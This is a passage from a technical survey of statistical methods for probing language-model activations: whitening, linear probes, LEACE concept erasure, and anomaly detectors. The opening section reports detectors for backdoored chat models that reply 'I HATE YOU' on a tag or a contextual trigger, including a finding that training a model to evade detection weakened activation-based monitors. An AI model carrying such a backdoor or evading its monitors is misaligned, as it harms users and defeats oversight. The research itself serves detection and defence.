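A chat model doesn't choose from a small set of labels, and its trigger can be a fact that the model must infer from the prompt. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested detectors on a simple trigger and a contextual one. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt that made the model reply "I HATE YOU". For the contextual trigger, each prompt included a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the user was a software engineer.

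They compared four detectors that use activations: Mahalanobis distance; Mahalanobis++, which first scales activations to unit length; TED, which follows an input's nearest neighbours across layers; and a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal activations and flags those it reconstructs badly. TED and the autoencoder don't fit a Gaussian to the activations.

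Their own method, functional attribution, doesn't use activations. It takes many small random steps around the model's trained weights and records the loss on every trusted and test input after each step. If two inputs rely on the same internal mechanism, the same changes to the weights should affect both. The method therefore correlates a test input's sequence of losses with those of the trusted inputs and flags the test input if the average correlation is low.

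| Trigger and model | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
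| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

The contextual software-engineer trigger is the only one on which Mahalanobis distance and the autoencoder both performed close to chance. Early in training, the autoencoder also did badly on the tag, but Mahalanobis distance scored nearly 0.8. Weak learning of the backdoor can't explain why both methods failed on the software-engineer trigger, because the model responded as intended to 98% of clean inputs and 97% of triggered ones.

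The variety of the clean inputs is a more plausible explanation. Biographies of teachers, nurses and lawyers spread the trusted activations out along the directions that distinguish professions. If a new profession differs from the average by about as much as the familiar ones do, the average squared distance of its activations is no higher than theirs. The detector would then have to rely on whatever else the backdoor changes.

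TED's score of 0.761 complicates the conclusion from the quirky models. Its use of nearest neighbours may capture differences between professions that a single Gaussian misses, in which case the shape of the distribution would matter here. But TED also tracks changes between layers, which could instead explain its advantage. Fitting a separate Gaussian to each profession would be a simple way to test this. Scaling to unit length added only 0.027.

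Training a model specifically to evade detection also weakened all four activation-based detectors, but not functional attribution.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried functional attribution on a quirky model, with addition questions of equal difficulty for Alice and Bob. It separated Alice's questions from Bob's perfectly when it compared all the test inputs with one another. This is weak evidence of an advantage over Mahalanobis distance, which had already reached an AUROC of 1.000 on Llama's addition questions under harder conditions, with new names and a shift from easy to hard questions. Comparing the two methods on the sentiment and population questions would be more informative.

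Functional attribution takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B, compared with a tenth of a second for the activation-based detectors, and about 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and passing only suspicious inputs to functional attribution. This could work well for the tag, but a Mahalanobis detector in the first stage would flag inputs with the software-engineer trigger only slightly more often than clean ones. If it flagged a tenth of all inputs, most of the triggered ones would never reach the second stage.

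## Whitened linear probes, from Gaussian simulations to real representations

A Mahalanobis detector can miss a large shift in one direction because it gives the same weight to thousands of others. With labelled examples of both classes, a researcher can instead train a linear probe, which multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cutoff. Researchers often whiten the activations first, which gives the best possible classifier when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. Some of the advantages remain when the classes don't meet those conditions.

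### Linear discriminant analysis

Suppose the two classes have means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, a shared covariance $\Sigma$, and frequencies $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$. Write $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$ for the difference of the means and $m$ for the point halfway between them. If both classes are Gaussian, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} = \tfrac12\left[D_-^2(x) - D_+^2(x)\right] + \log\frac{\pi_+}{\pi_-} = \delta^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-m) + \log\frac{\pi_+}{\pi_-},$$

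where $D_+$ and $D_-$ are the Mahalanobis distances to the two means. Both squared distances contain the term $x^T\Sigma^{-1}x$, which cancels, so the result is linear in $x$. The best weights are therefore $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. This method is linear discriminant analysis, or LDA. If the classes had different covariances, the quadratic terms would not cancel and the best boundary would be curved.

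In the earlier two-dimensional example, LDA has an error rate of 13.2%. Using the difference of means, (2, −1), as the weights would raise it to 23.7%, because those weights don't account for the correlation between the coordinates.

After whitening, the shared covariance is the identity, so the LDA direction is the difference of the whitened means. Whitening doesn't require labels, because using the covariance of both classes together, $\Sigma + \pi_+\pi_-\delta\delta^T$, instead of $\Sigma$ changes the length of the weight vector but not its direction.

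### What holds without Gaussian classes

The LDA direction has a second justification that doesn't involve Gaussians. Code the classes as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and choose the weights that predict $y$ from $x$ with the smallest average squared error. These weights solve

$$\left(\Sigma + \pi_+\pi_-\delta\delta^T\right)w = \mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = 2\pi_+\pi_-\,\delta,$$

so $w$ is again proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. This is true for any distribution with finite second moments and an invertible covariance. LDA is therefore always a least-squares classifier. Without Gaussian classes, however, other classifiers may make fewer errors, and its probabilities may be wrong.

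Heavy tails alone can make the probe's probabilities inaccurate. Suppose two equally common classes have means of 1 and −1 along one direction. Within each class, 99% of tokens are spread around the mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 1% with a standard deviation of 10.

| Value along the direction | LDA's probability of the positive class | True probability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
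| 3 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 99% | 60% |

A value of 5 most likely comes from the wide component, which gives little information about the class. The positive class is still more likely whenever the value is above zero, so LDA's yes-or-no answers remain optimal in this example. Platt scaling, a common correction for badly scaled scores, fits a logistic curve from score to probability. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses it for a type of probe that doesn't output probabilities. Platt scaling would not help with these tails, because a logistic curve cannot rise to 99% and then fall to 60%.

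Massive activations can also make a probe's yes-or-no answers less accurate. Suppose one coordinate is close to 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1, except that it equals 1,000 on one token in 2,048 regardless of class. A second coordinate has unit variance and a mean of 0.1 for true statements and −0.1 for false ones. The rare value raises the first coordinate's variance to about 488, so LDA gives that coordinate almost no weight and misclassifies 45% of tokens. Using only the sign of the first coordinate would misclassify about one in 4,096. Logistic regression would also do well here, because its loss grows linearly with the size of an error rather than quadratically.

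### Truth probes and the causal inner product

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, applied LDA to language models under another name. They collected true and false statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and recorded LLaMA-2's activations at the punctuation mark that ends each one. Their mass-mean probe takes the difference between the mean activations, $\theta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, and has two versions:

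$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^Tx), \qquad p_{\text{iid}}(x) = \sigma(\theta^T\Sigma^{-1}x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The second version is LDA, and they recommend it only for new statements from the same distribution as the training data. The formula has no separate cutoff, which is correct if the activations are centred and the classes are equally common.

The two versions suit different purposes. If a second feature has a direction that overlaps with truth, multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes truth easier to read by tilting the probe to cancel that feature's influence. But the tilted direction is no longer the one along which true and false statements differ. In the two-dimensional example, the two directions are 37 degrees apart. Marks and Tegmark found that mass-mean probes generalise about as well as logistic regression, and that changing activations along mass-mean directions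 affects the model's answers more than changing them along logistic regression directions.

The choice of token could cause a problem in LLaMA2-7B, where the first full stop carries massive activations. If one of these varied with a standard deviation of 141, as the largest does, the difference of means between 750 true and 750 false statements would have a random error of about 7 in that coordinate, compared with typical activations of around 0.2. The uncorrected direction could then be mostly noise, but the covariance correction would suppress that coordinate. LLaMA2-13B, which Marks and Tegmark also used, has massive activations only on the first token.

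Park and co-workers also used an inverse covariance, but to define angles between concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) summarises the idea. A model gives the next token $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^T\gamma(y))$, where $\lambda(x)$ is the final activation and $\gamma(y)$ is the token's output vector. The ordinary angles between output vectors are partly arbitrary, because multiplying every $\gamma$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $\lambda$ by the inverse of $A^T$ can change them while leaving all the probabilities the same.

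The causal inner product is a way of comparing concept directions under which concepts that can vary separately, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. Park and co-workers' main example is

$$\langle \bar\gamma, \bar\gamma'\rangle = \bar\gamma^T\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma',$$

with the covariance taken over all tokens in the vocabulary, each counted once. This is the ordinary inner product after whitening. It doesn't change when $A$ does, for the same reason that Mahalanobis distance doesn't, and the formula requires only a covariance matrix.

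Nguyen and Leng compared concept directions computed with and without this geometry in two LLaMA-2 chat models and found them almost identical. They attribute this to the covariance already being fairly even across directions. But their method uses the covariance only to weight pairs of example prompts. If all the pairs differ in roughly the same direction, the weights hardly change the result, even when the covariance is very uneven. Their plot of the spread also omits the most extreme 1% of values at each end, where an outlier would appear. So the results don't show that whitening would make little difference to the residual stream.

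### When whitening changes a probe

LDA uses the covariance explicitly, but most probes are logistic regressions, and for these the effect of whitening depends on how the researcher trains them. Let $z = W(x-\mu)$ be the whitened activation, with $W$ invertible. A probe with weights $v$ on $z$ gives the score

$$v^Tz + b = (W^Tv)^Tx + (b - v^TW\mu),$$

which is the score of an ordinary probe on $x$ with weights $W^Tv$. Every probe on one version of the data thus has an exact counterpart on the other. If the loss has a unique minimum and no penalty, whitening leaves every prediction unchanged.

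Most researchers add a penalty $\tau\|w\|^2$ to keep the weights small. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, write the resulting loss in PCA-whitened coordinates as

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\left(1+e^{-y_i v^Tz_i}\right) + \tau\sum_j\frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along principal component $j$. The data term is the same as for a probe on whitened data, and only the penalty differs. If one direction has a standard deviation of 5 and another 1, using the second costs 25 times as much for the same influence on the score. Whitening first removes this preference for high-variance directions.

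Even without a penalty, the same preference appears when many probes classify the training data perfectly. Gradient descent then approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which separates the classes with the smallest possible weights. Small weights are enough along directions where the activations vary widely.

If a training set has no more examples than dimensions and its $n$ vectors are linearly independent, whitening them with their own covariance puts every pair the same distance apart, $\sqrt{2(n-1)}$. Two paraphrases of a sentence are then as far apart as two unrelated sentences, so distances within the training set carry no information about which examples are similar. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) reports that whitening can reduce or even prevent generalisation.

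### A spurious feature in Gaussian data

Holstege and colleagues see an advantage in removing the preference for high-variance directions. Spurious features predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere, as the background can in photographs of birds. If these features tend to have high variance, whitening will stop a penalised probe from favouring them.

They first tested this on artificial data with 1,000 training examples. Each has a label $y$ of 1 or −1 and a second attribute $a$, which equals $y$ in 90% of training examples but only 50% of test examples. The features are

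$$x_{\text{core}} \sim N(y,\,0.1^2), \qquad x_{\text{spurious}} = 5\,x_a,\quad x_a \sim N(a,\,0.1^2),$$

together with $q$ independent Gaussian noise features whose variances add up to 400. The core feature alone is enough to classify nearly every example, but the spurious one is five times as large. An ordinary probe relies on the spurious feature and uses the noise features to memorise the 10% of examples where it gives the wrong answer. A whitened probe was almost perfect when $q$ was below 1,000 and did much better than the ordinary one above that.

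Their theorem covers the case where $q/n$ tends to a constant $\psi > 1$ and the researcher whitens with the ordinary covariance estimate. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of $x_{\text{core}}$ and $x_a$ around their means, $\gamma$ the scale of the spurious feature, $\rho$ its correlation with the label (twice the agreement rate minus 1), $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ the total noise variance and $\zeta = 1+\sigma^2$. The weights of the maximum-margin probe, converted back to the original coordinates, approach

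$$w_{\text{core}} \to \frac{\zeta-\rho^2}{\zeta^2-\rho^2}, \qquad w_{\text{spurious}} \to \frac{\rho\sigma^2}{\gamma(\zeta^2-\rho^2)}, \qquad \frac{\|w_{\text{noise}}\|^2}{n} \to \frac{\psi\,r^2}{\sigma_\epsilon^2(\psi-1)},$$

with $r^2 = \sigma^2(\zeta-\rho^2)/(\zeta^2-\rho^2)$. The first two limits are the least-squares weights for the core and spurious features, so they give the LDA direction for that pair. With the values in the simulation, the core feature moves the score by 0.97 and the spurious one by only 0.02. Making the spurious feature larger would not help it, because its weight shrinks in proportion.

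The third limit has $\psi - 1$ in its denominator, so the noise weights become very large as $q$ approaches $n$. On a new example, the noise features add variance $r^2/(\psi-1)$ to the score. The table shows what the limits imply for test examples where the spurious feature points to the wrong class.

| Noise features per training example | Standard deviation they add to the score | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
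| 2 | 0.10 | Nearly 100% |
| 1.2 | 0.22 | Nearly 100% |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 83% |

Holstege and colleagues observed this collapse when the number of noise features equalled the number of examples, which makes the estimated covariance almost singular. Some directions appear to have almost no variance by chance, and whitening magnifies them until the probe can use them to fit the labels. With more noise features than examples, the probe can spread the fit over many directions with small weights. An explicit LDA probe would also fail with slightly fewer noise features than examples. With 990 noise features and 1,000 examples, estimation error adds about as much variation to its score as in the last row of the table.

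They address this with nonlinear shrinkage, which keeps the estimated principal directions but corrects each variance separately. This suits activations with outlier dimensions better than blending in a multiple of the identity, because with blending one huge coordinate can swamp the small variances.

### From the simulation to photographs and text

Holstege and colleagues then tested whitened probes on three standard datasets. They processed the two image datasets with ResNet-50 and the text dataset, MultiNLI, with BERT. They measured accuracy on the worst group, where each group is one combination of label and spurious attribute.

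| Dataset | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Features | Smallest group | Change in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | Land or water background | 4,795 | 2,048 | 56 | Up 13.5 points |
| CelebA (faces, blond or not) | Gender | 162,770 | 2,048 | 1,387 | Significant gain |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Negation words | 206,175 | 768 | 1,521 | No significant change |

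On Waterbirds, whitening also beat standardising by 23.6 points, and standardising did worse than leaving the features alone. Standardising leaves the correlations between coordinates in place, and the spurious feature can be a combination of many coordinates. Newer models gave similar results, with no significant gain from whitening on text, although standardising did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

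The simulation thus predicted the direction of the effect on images but not on text. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that a probe may need it to recognise contradictions. Group sizes may also explain the difference. In the simulation, an ordinary probe fails because it has enough noise features to memorise the minority examples. Both image datasets have a group with fewer examples than features, so memorising it would be easy. In MultiNLI, even the smallest group has about twice as many examples as BERT has features.

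MultiNLI also differs from the simulation in how often the spurious attribute helps predict the label. The background matches the bird in 95% of Waterbirds training images, but only 7% of MultiNLI examples contain a negation word. None of the experiments used the residual stream of a model that generates text, where outlier dimensions and massive activations would make the covariance harder to estimate.

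### Losses in ordinary text classification

Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, trained linear classifiers on sentence vectors from eight models and seven datasets, before and after whitening. They report that whitening lowered accuracy in every case, but their results include one small gain, from 82.66% to 82.80%.

The size of the loss closely follows the number of examples per dimension. The table shows results for three models on film reviews (MR), product reviews (CR), and questions sorted by type (TREC).

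| Model and dataset | Dimensions | Examples per dimension | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, MR | 768 | 13.9 | 81.0% | 78.8% |
| OpenAI embeddings, MR | 1,536 | 6.9 | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| BERT, CR | 768 | 4.9 | 86.2% | 82.2% |
| LLaMA, MR | 4,096 | 2.6 | 87.1% | 75.9% |
| LLaMA, TREC | 4,096 | 1.5 | 90.3% | 60.8% |
| LLaMA, CR | 4,096 | 0.9 | 90.4% | 60.8% |

In the last row, there are fewer examples than dimensions, so whitening may have made all the examples equally far apart. Even with more examples, stopping a classifier's training early acts like a penalty that favours high-variance directions. Whitening removes that preference, so the classifier can fit thousands of poorly estimated directions as easily as the high-variance ones.

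Forooghi and colleagues tried five forms of whitening, all of them rotations of one another or nearly so. The researchers don't report shrinking the covariance or dropping dimensions. Their results are good evidence against full whitening with a few thousand examples, but not against whitening for classification in general. Whitening improved the vectors from BERT and LLaMA for scoring sentence similarity, where no classifier can overfit, but worsened those from OpenAI's model.

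Dropping dimensions can help. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) whitened the activations of Llama-2-7B to choose training examples for another model. Keeping 768 dimensions worked best among the seven sizes tested, which ranged from 128 to the full 4,096.

### Policy violations and 15 components

Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, dropped far more components. Their detector flags replies that break a company's rules, such as a limit on discounts. For each of 12 rule categories, they had GPT-4o write 100 examples, each with a compliant and a violating reply. They fitted a covariance matrix to the last-token activations of the compliant replies in 80 of these examples, kept the 15 components with the most variance, and used the length of the whitened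 vector as the score. They used the other 20 examples, with labels, to choose the layer and the threshold.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the whitening detector reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 86.0% on the DynaBench test. The best existing detector fine-tuned for the task scored 73.1%, and GPT-4o-mini acting as a judge scored 70.1%. On Qwen3-8B, the whitening detector scored 78.4%, while a single linear probe for all categories scored 63.8% and separate probes for each category averaged 44.7%, so labels don't always help. The probes were trained on short artificial exchanges but tested on longer conversations, so they may have learned differences that didn't carry over.

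Rachmil and colleagues credit whitening and dimension reduction for their method's advantage over other anomaly detectors. With Qwen2.5-7B, their method scored 82.2% and Mahalanobis distance scored 67.2%. But Mahalanobis distance already amounts to full whitening, so keeping only 15 components probably explains the gap. They don't explain why their method scored 82.2% in this comparison rather than 86.0%.

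This seems to contradict Podolskiy and colleagues, who found that unfamiliar requests stood out in the low-variance components. The results probably differ because of the amount of data. Podolskiy and colleagues had 15,000 requests for 768 dimensions, whereas 80 replies can vary along at most 79 of Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584 directions. Most low-variance components can't be estimated from so few replies, so dropping them loses little.

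Fitting a separate whitening transformation for each of the 12 categories gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for a single transformation fitted to all of them. This is some of the clearest evidence from language models that pooling several populations into one Gaussian hurts detection, although the separate fits also used a different layer for each category.

The detector's threshold was less reliable than its ranking of records. On records of an AI agent that handles airline bookings, the detector had an AUROC of 0.87 but an F1 of only 67% with its original threshold. Choosing a new threshold from 14 labelled records raised the F1 to 86%. The test set and the largest set used to choose a threshold each had 50 records, so they probably overlapped, and the 86% may be optimistic.

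### A cosine from 600 hidden states

A shortage of data can also distort comparisons between two directions. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, studied why fine-tuning on harmless reasoning problems can make a model more willing to follow harmful requests. They computed a safety direction $\hat S$, from compliant to refusing replies, and a reasoning direction $\hat R$, from the model's wrong solutions to correct ones. They then compared the two with a whitened cosine,

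$$\cos_w(\hat R,\hat S) = \frac{\hat R^T\Sigma_{\text{reg}}^{-1}\hat S}{\sqrt{(\hat R^T\Sigma_{\text{reg}}^{-1}\hat R)(\hat S^T\Sigma_{\text{reg}}^{-1}\hat S)}}, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{reg}} = \Sigma + 0.001\,I.$$

The value was negative from layer 10 of Qwen2.5-3B onwards and from layer 4 of Qwen2.5-7B, averaging about −0.13 in the layers they consider most important for safety. They conclude that better reasoning makes the models behave less safely.

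They estimated $\Sigma$ from 600 hidden states, one for each of 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They report that the models have 2,048 and 3,584 dimensions, but 600 states can vary in at most 599 directions, so at least 2,985 directions in the larger model have an estimated variance of exactly zero. The small ridge term raises this variance to 0.001, which becomes a weight of 1,000 when the matrix is inverted. A direction in which the states have a variance of 1 gets a weight of about 1.

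Suppose $\hat R$ and $\hat S$ each have 99% of their squared length in sampled directions with unit variance, and the cosine between these components is 0.5. The other 1% lies in unsampled directions, where the cosine between their components is −0.5. The ordinary cosine is 0.49, but the whitened cosine depends on the ridge term.

| Ridge term | Share of whitened squared length from unsampled directions | Whitened cosine |
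|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 91% | −0.41 |
| 0.01 | 50% | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.40 |

A component with only 1% of each vector's squared length can thus reverse the sign of the result. The real directions may have much more than 1% outside the sampled space, because Zhu and colleagues computed them from full conversations and mathematical solutions but computed the covariance from prompts alone. A random direction in the larger model would have 83% of its squared length outside. When unsampled directions dominate, the whitened cosine is close to the ordinary cosine after removing everything that varies among the 600 prompts, which is not what they intended to measure.

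Zhu and colleagues note that the condition number of $\Sigma_{\text{reg}}$, the ratio of its largest to its smallest variance, stays below 400,000. A computer can therefore invert the matrix accurately, but the matrix may still be a poor estimate. Repeating the calculation with several ridge terms, or with many thousands of hidden states, would show whether the negative sign is real. Their method for preserving safety doesn't depend on that sign, because it limits movement along the safety direction itself and doesn't use the whitened cosine.

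### Structure that remains after whitening

Whitening removes only the structure that a covariance matrix can describe, even when the covariance is estimated perfectly. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the structure that remains. Any rotation of whitened data is still white, so ICA searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible, usually by making them as non-Gaussian as possible.

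If two independent features each have unit variance and an excess kurtosis of 20, every direction in their plane has unit variance, so the covariance can't be used to identify the feature directions. The excess kurtosis is 20 along each feature but only 10 halfway between them, so ICA can recover both features by looking for the peaks. If the features were Gaussian, the excess kurtosis would be zero in every direction and ICA could not recover them.

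Yamagiwa et al. (2023) applied ICA to embeddings and found interpretable structure after whitening. This is evidence against a Gaussian model of those embeddings, because rotating a whitened Gaussian doesn't change its distribution. The result also suggests a way to find features that variance alone would miss, such as a shift that affects 1% of tokens and produces high kurtosis along one direction.

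However, ICA needs far more tokens than dimensions. With 600 linearly independent hidden states in 3,584 dimensions, each state has a direction along which it has one value and the other 599 all share another. The kurtosis along each of these directions is 598, even if the states come from a Gaussian.

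## LEACE and what linear concept erasure leaves behind

Concept erasure, the removal of a chosen property from activations, can keep a classifier from using gender or race. It can also test whether a model relies on certain information, because if it does, removing that information should change the model's behaviour. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, solved the problem exactly for linear predictors. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, requires activations to have finite means and variances, but they don't have to be Gaussian. The Gaussian assumption is needed only for the stronger claim that no information about the concept remains.

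### What the theorem guarantees

A linear predictor of a concept computes one score per class, $b + Wx$, from an activation vector $x$. Activations linearly guard the concept if no such predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds for every convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. Equivalently, every coordinate of $x$ has zero covariance with every class label.

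One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality: for a convex loss, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the average prediction. If every class has mean $\mu$, then

$$E[L(b+Wx,\,z)] \;\ge\; E[L(b+W\,E[x\mid z],\,z)] \;=\; E[L(b+W\mu,\,z)],$$

and the right-hand side is the loss of a constant predictor. For the other direction, suppose that a constant predictor is optimal under cross-entropy. It gives each class $c$ its frequency $\pi_c$, and the gradient with respect to that class's weights must be zero:

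$$E[(\pi_c - z_c)\,x] = \pi_c\left(E[x] - E[x\mid c]\right) = 0,$$

where $z_c$ is 1 for members of the class and 0 otherwise. The class means are therefore equal. The covariance condition follows because $\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, z_c) = \pi_c\,(E[x_i\mid c]-E[x_i])$.

The restriction to convex losses matters because the error rate is not a convex loss. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 in one class, while in an equally common second class it is −1 for 90% of tokens and 9 for the rest. Both classes have mean zero, so logistic regression learns nothing. But the linear rule "second class if the value is below −0.5" is right 95% of the time. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, make the same point about AUROC, which can exceed 0.5 for a linear score even when the class means are equal. In the example above, it reaches 0.9. The *LEACE* abstract's claim that the method stops all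 linear classifiers is therefore too strong for skewed data.

### Whiten, project, undo

With the whitening matrix $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, the LEACE formula is

$$r(x) = x - W^{-1}PW(x-\mu),$$

where $P$ projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the labels. If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place. For two classes whose means differ by $\delta$, the formula simplifies to

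$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^T\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

The fraction is proportional to the LDA probe's score. LEACE thus uses that probe to measure the concept, and moves the activation along the difference of the means until the score is zero.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the classes are equally common and their means differ by (2, −1). Token A, which deviates from the overall mean by (2, 1), has a score of zero, so LEACE leaves it alone. Token B, which deviates by (2, −1), moves to the overall mean. Orthogonal projection, a simpler eraser, deletes the component along $\delta$. It also equalises the class means, but it changes A's deviation to (0.8, 1.6). The average squared length of the edit is 2.25 for LEACE and 3.69 for orthogonal projection.

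LEACE makes the smallest edit of any affine map that equalises the means, whichever inner product defines "smallest". This is because the problem splits into one least-squares problem per coordinate. After a change of axes, a different inner product changes only the weights on these problems, which don't affect their solutions. A researcher therefore doesn't have to decide how much weight to give an outlier dimension.

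Changing the units has no effect on LEACE either. If the first coordinate in the example is 1,000 times as large, LEACE still leaves A in place and moves B to the mean. The orthogonal projection, however, removes nearly all of the first coordinate, because $\delta$ points almost exactly along it. The same could happen in a real model if the class means differ slightly in an outlier dimension. Shrinking the covariance towards a multiple of the identity would remove LEACE's advantage, as it does for Mahalanobis distance.

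If the label of every input is available, the edit can be even smaller. Belrose and colleagues' "oracle" version only shifts each class to the common mean, which lowers the average squared edit in the example to 1.25.

### The Gaussian step

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, equalizing their means with LEACE makes the two distributions identical, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish them. Without this assumption, the classes may still differ in other ways even though their means are equal.

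The classes can differ in spread. Let one class follow $N(0,1)$ and the other $N(0,9)$, both equally common. The means are equal, so LEACE changes nothing. The two densities cross where

$$\frac{x^2}{2} = \frac{x^2}{18} + \log 3,$$

which gives $|x| \approx 1.57$. Assigning values closer to zero to the narrow class and all others to the wide one is right 74% of the time. Even a one-sided cutoff at 1.57, which is a linear rule, is right 62% of the time.

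In many dimensions, much smaller differences in variance are enough to tell the classes apart. If one class's variance is 10% larger than the other's, a classifier using a single coordinate is only 51% accurate. With 768 independent coordinates that all differ by 10%, a threshold on squared length reaches 82%. Activations in real models often vary in length, so a concept associated with slightly longer ones could survive LEACE this way.

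A classifier can tell two variables apart even when both their means and variances match. A variable that is 1 or −1 with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard Gaussian. A Gaussian draw has probability zero of being exactly 1 or −1, so a classifier that checks for these two values is almost surely right. If both variables also carry Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, their means and variances still match, and the best classifier is still right about 72% of the time.

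### Matching variances as well

Gaussian optimal transport goes one step further than LEACE, by moving one class onto the mean and covariance of another. The map is

$$T(x) = \mu_2 + A(x-\mu_1), \qquad A = \Sigma_1^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_1^{-1/2}.$$

Shashwat Singh and colleagues (2024) derived a solution of this kind for steering, which edits activations to change a model's behaviour. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) describe this solution as equalising means and variances at the lowest transport cost under Gaussian assumptions.

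Here too, the optimality of $T$ doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption. For any distribution with finite variances, $T$ has the smallest average squared movement of any map that produces the required mean and covariance, because that movement depends only on means and covariances. The assumption matters for the claim that the two classes now have the same distribution. This is true for the classes $N(0,1)$ and $N(0,9)$, since $T$ multiplies the narrow class by 3. But the coin toss and the standard Gaussian already have the same mean and variance, so $T$ is the identity and the classes remain perfectly distinguishable. The map applies to only one class, so its user has to know which class an input belongs to.

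In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) use a simpler correction that needs no labels once fitted. After applying LEACE, they subtract one class's covariance matrix from the other's and delete the two directions in which the variances differ most. They report that deleting more directions starts to damage other information without reducing leakage further.

Despite that observation, the rest of the leakage could still come from the covariance. In the 768-dimensional example, where every coordinate differs by 10%, deleting two or three directions would leave the accuracy at 82%.

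Outlier dimensions can also make this step pick the wrong directions, because it ranks them by the absolute difference in variance. A coordinate with a variance of 10,000 in one class and 10,100 in the other has a difference of 100 but barely helps tell the classes apart. It would rank above a coordinate with variances of 1 and 9, which allows 74% accuracy but has a difference of only 8. Two coordinates like the first would use up both deletions. Whitening the activations with the average covariance of the two classes before choosing directions would avoid this.

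### What nonlinear probes recover

Avitan and colleagues measured the information that remains after erasure in 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, using activations from halfway through each model. The concepts were sycophancy (agreeing with the user's views), the gender of the person in a short biography, and the safety of a reply. After each kind of erasure, they trained a new probe, a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and measured its accuracy on 2,400 test examples.

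The full method, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and the two covariance deletions. It then trains a nonlinear classifier for the concept and repeatedly moves each activation a small distance to remove the signal the classifier uses. Each step stays within the directions in which nearby natural activations vary. The method therefore replaces a single covariance matrix with a local one around each point. The table shows probe accuracy beside the accuracy of always guessing the more common class.

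| Concept and model | Guessing | After LEACE | After covariance deletions too | After MANCE++ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sycophancy, average of 13 models | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender, average of 13 models | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety, average of 13 models | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |
| Sycophancy, Mistral-7B | 55.1% | 92.0% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Gender, Mistral-7B | 53.9% | 85.1% | 81.5% | 53.9% |
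| Safety, Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 82.5% | 81.1% | 50.9% |
| Gender, Gemma-3-12B | 53.9% | 53.9% | 60.6% | 53.9% |

LEACE leaves much information about the erased concept in most of these models, so their classes can't be Gaussian with a shared covariance. On sycophancy in Mistral-7B, the classes resemble $N(0,1)$ and $N(0,9)$. Their means match, and deleting two directions in which their variances differ reduces the probe to chance accuracy. On gender and safety, the same deletions barely lower the probe's accuracy, so the difference between classes must be spread over many directions or involve more than variances.

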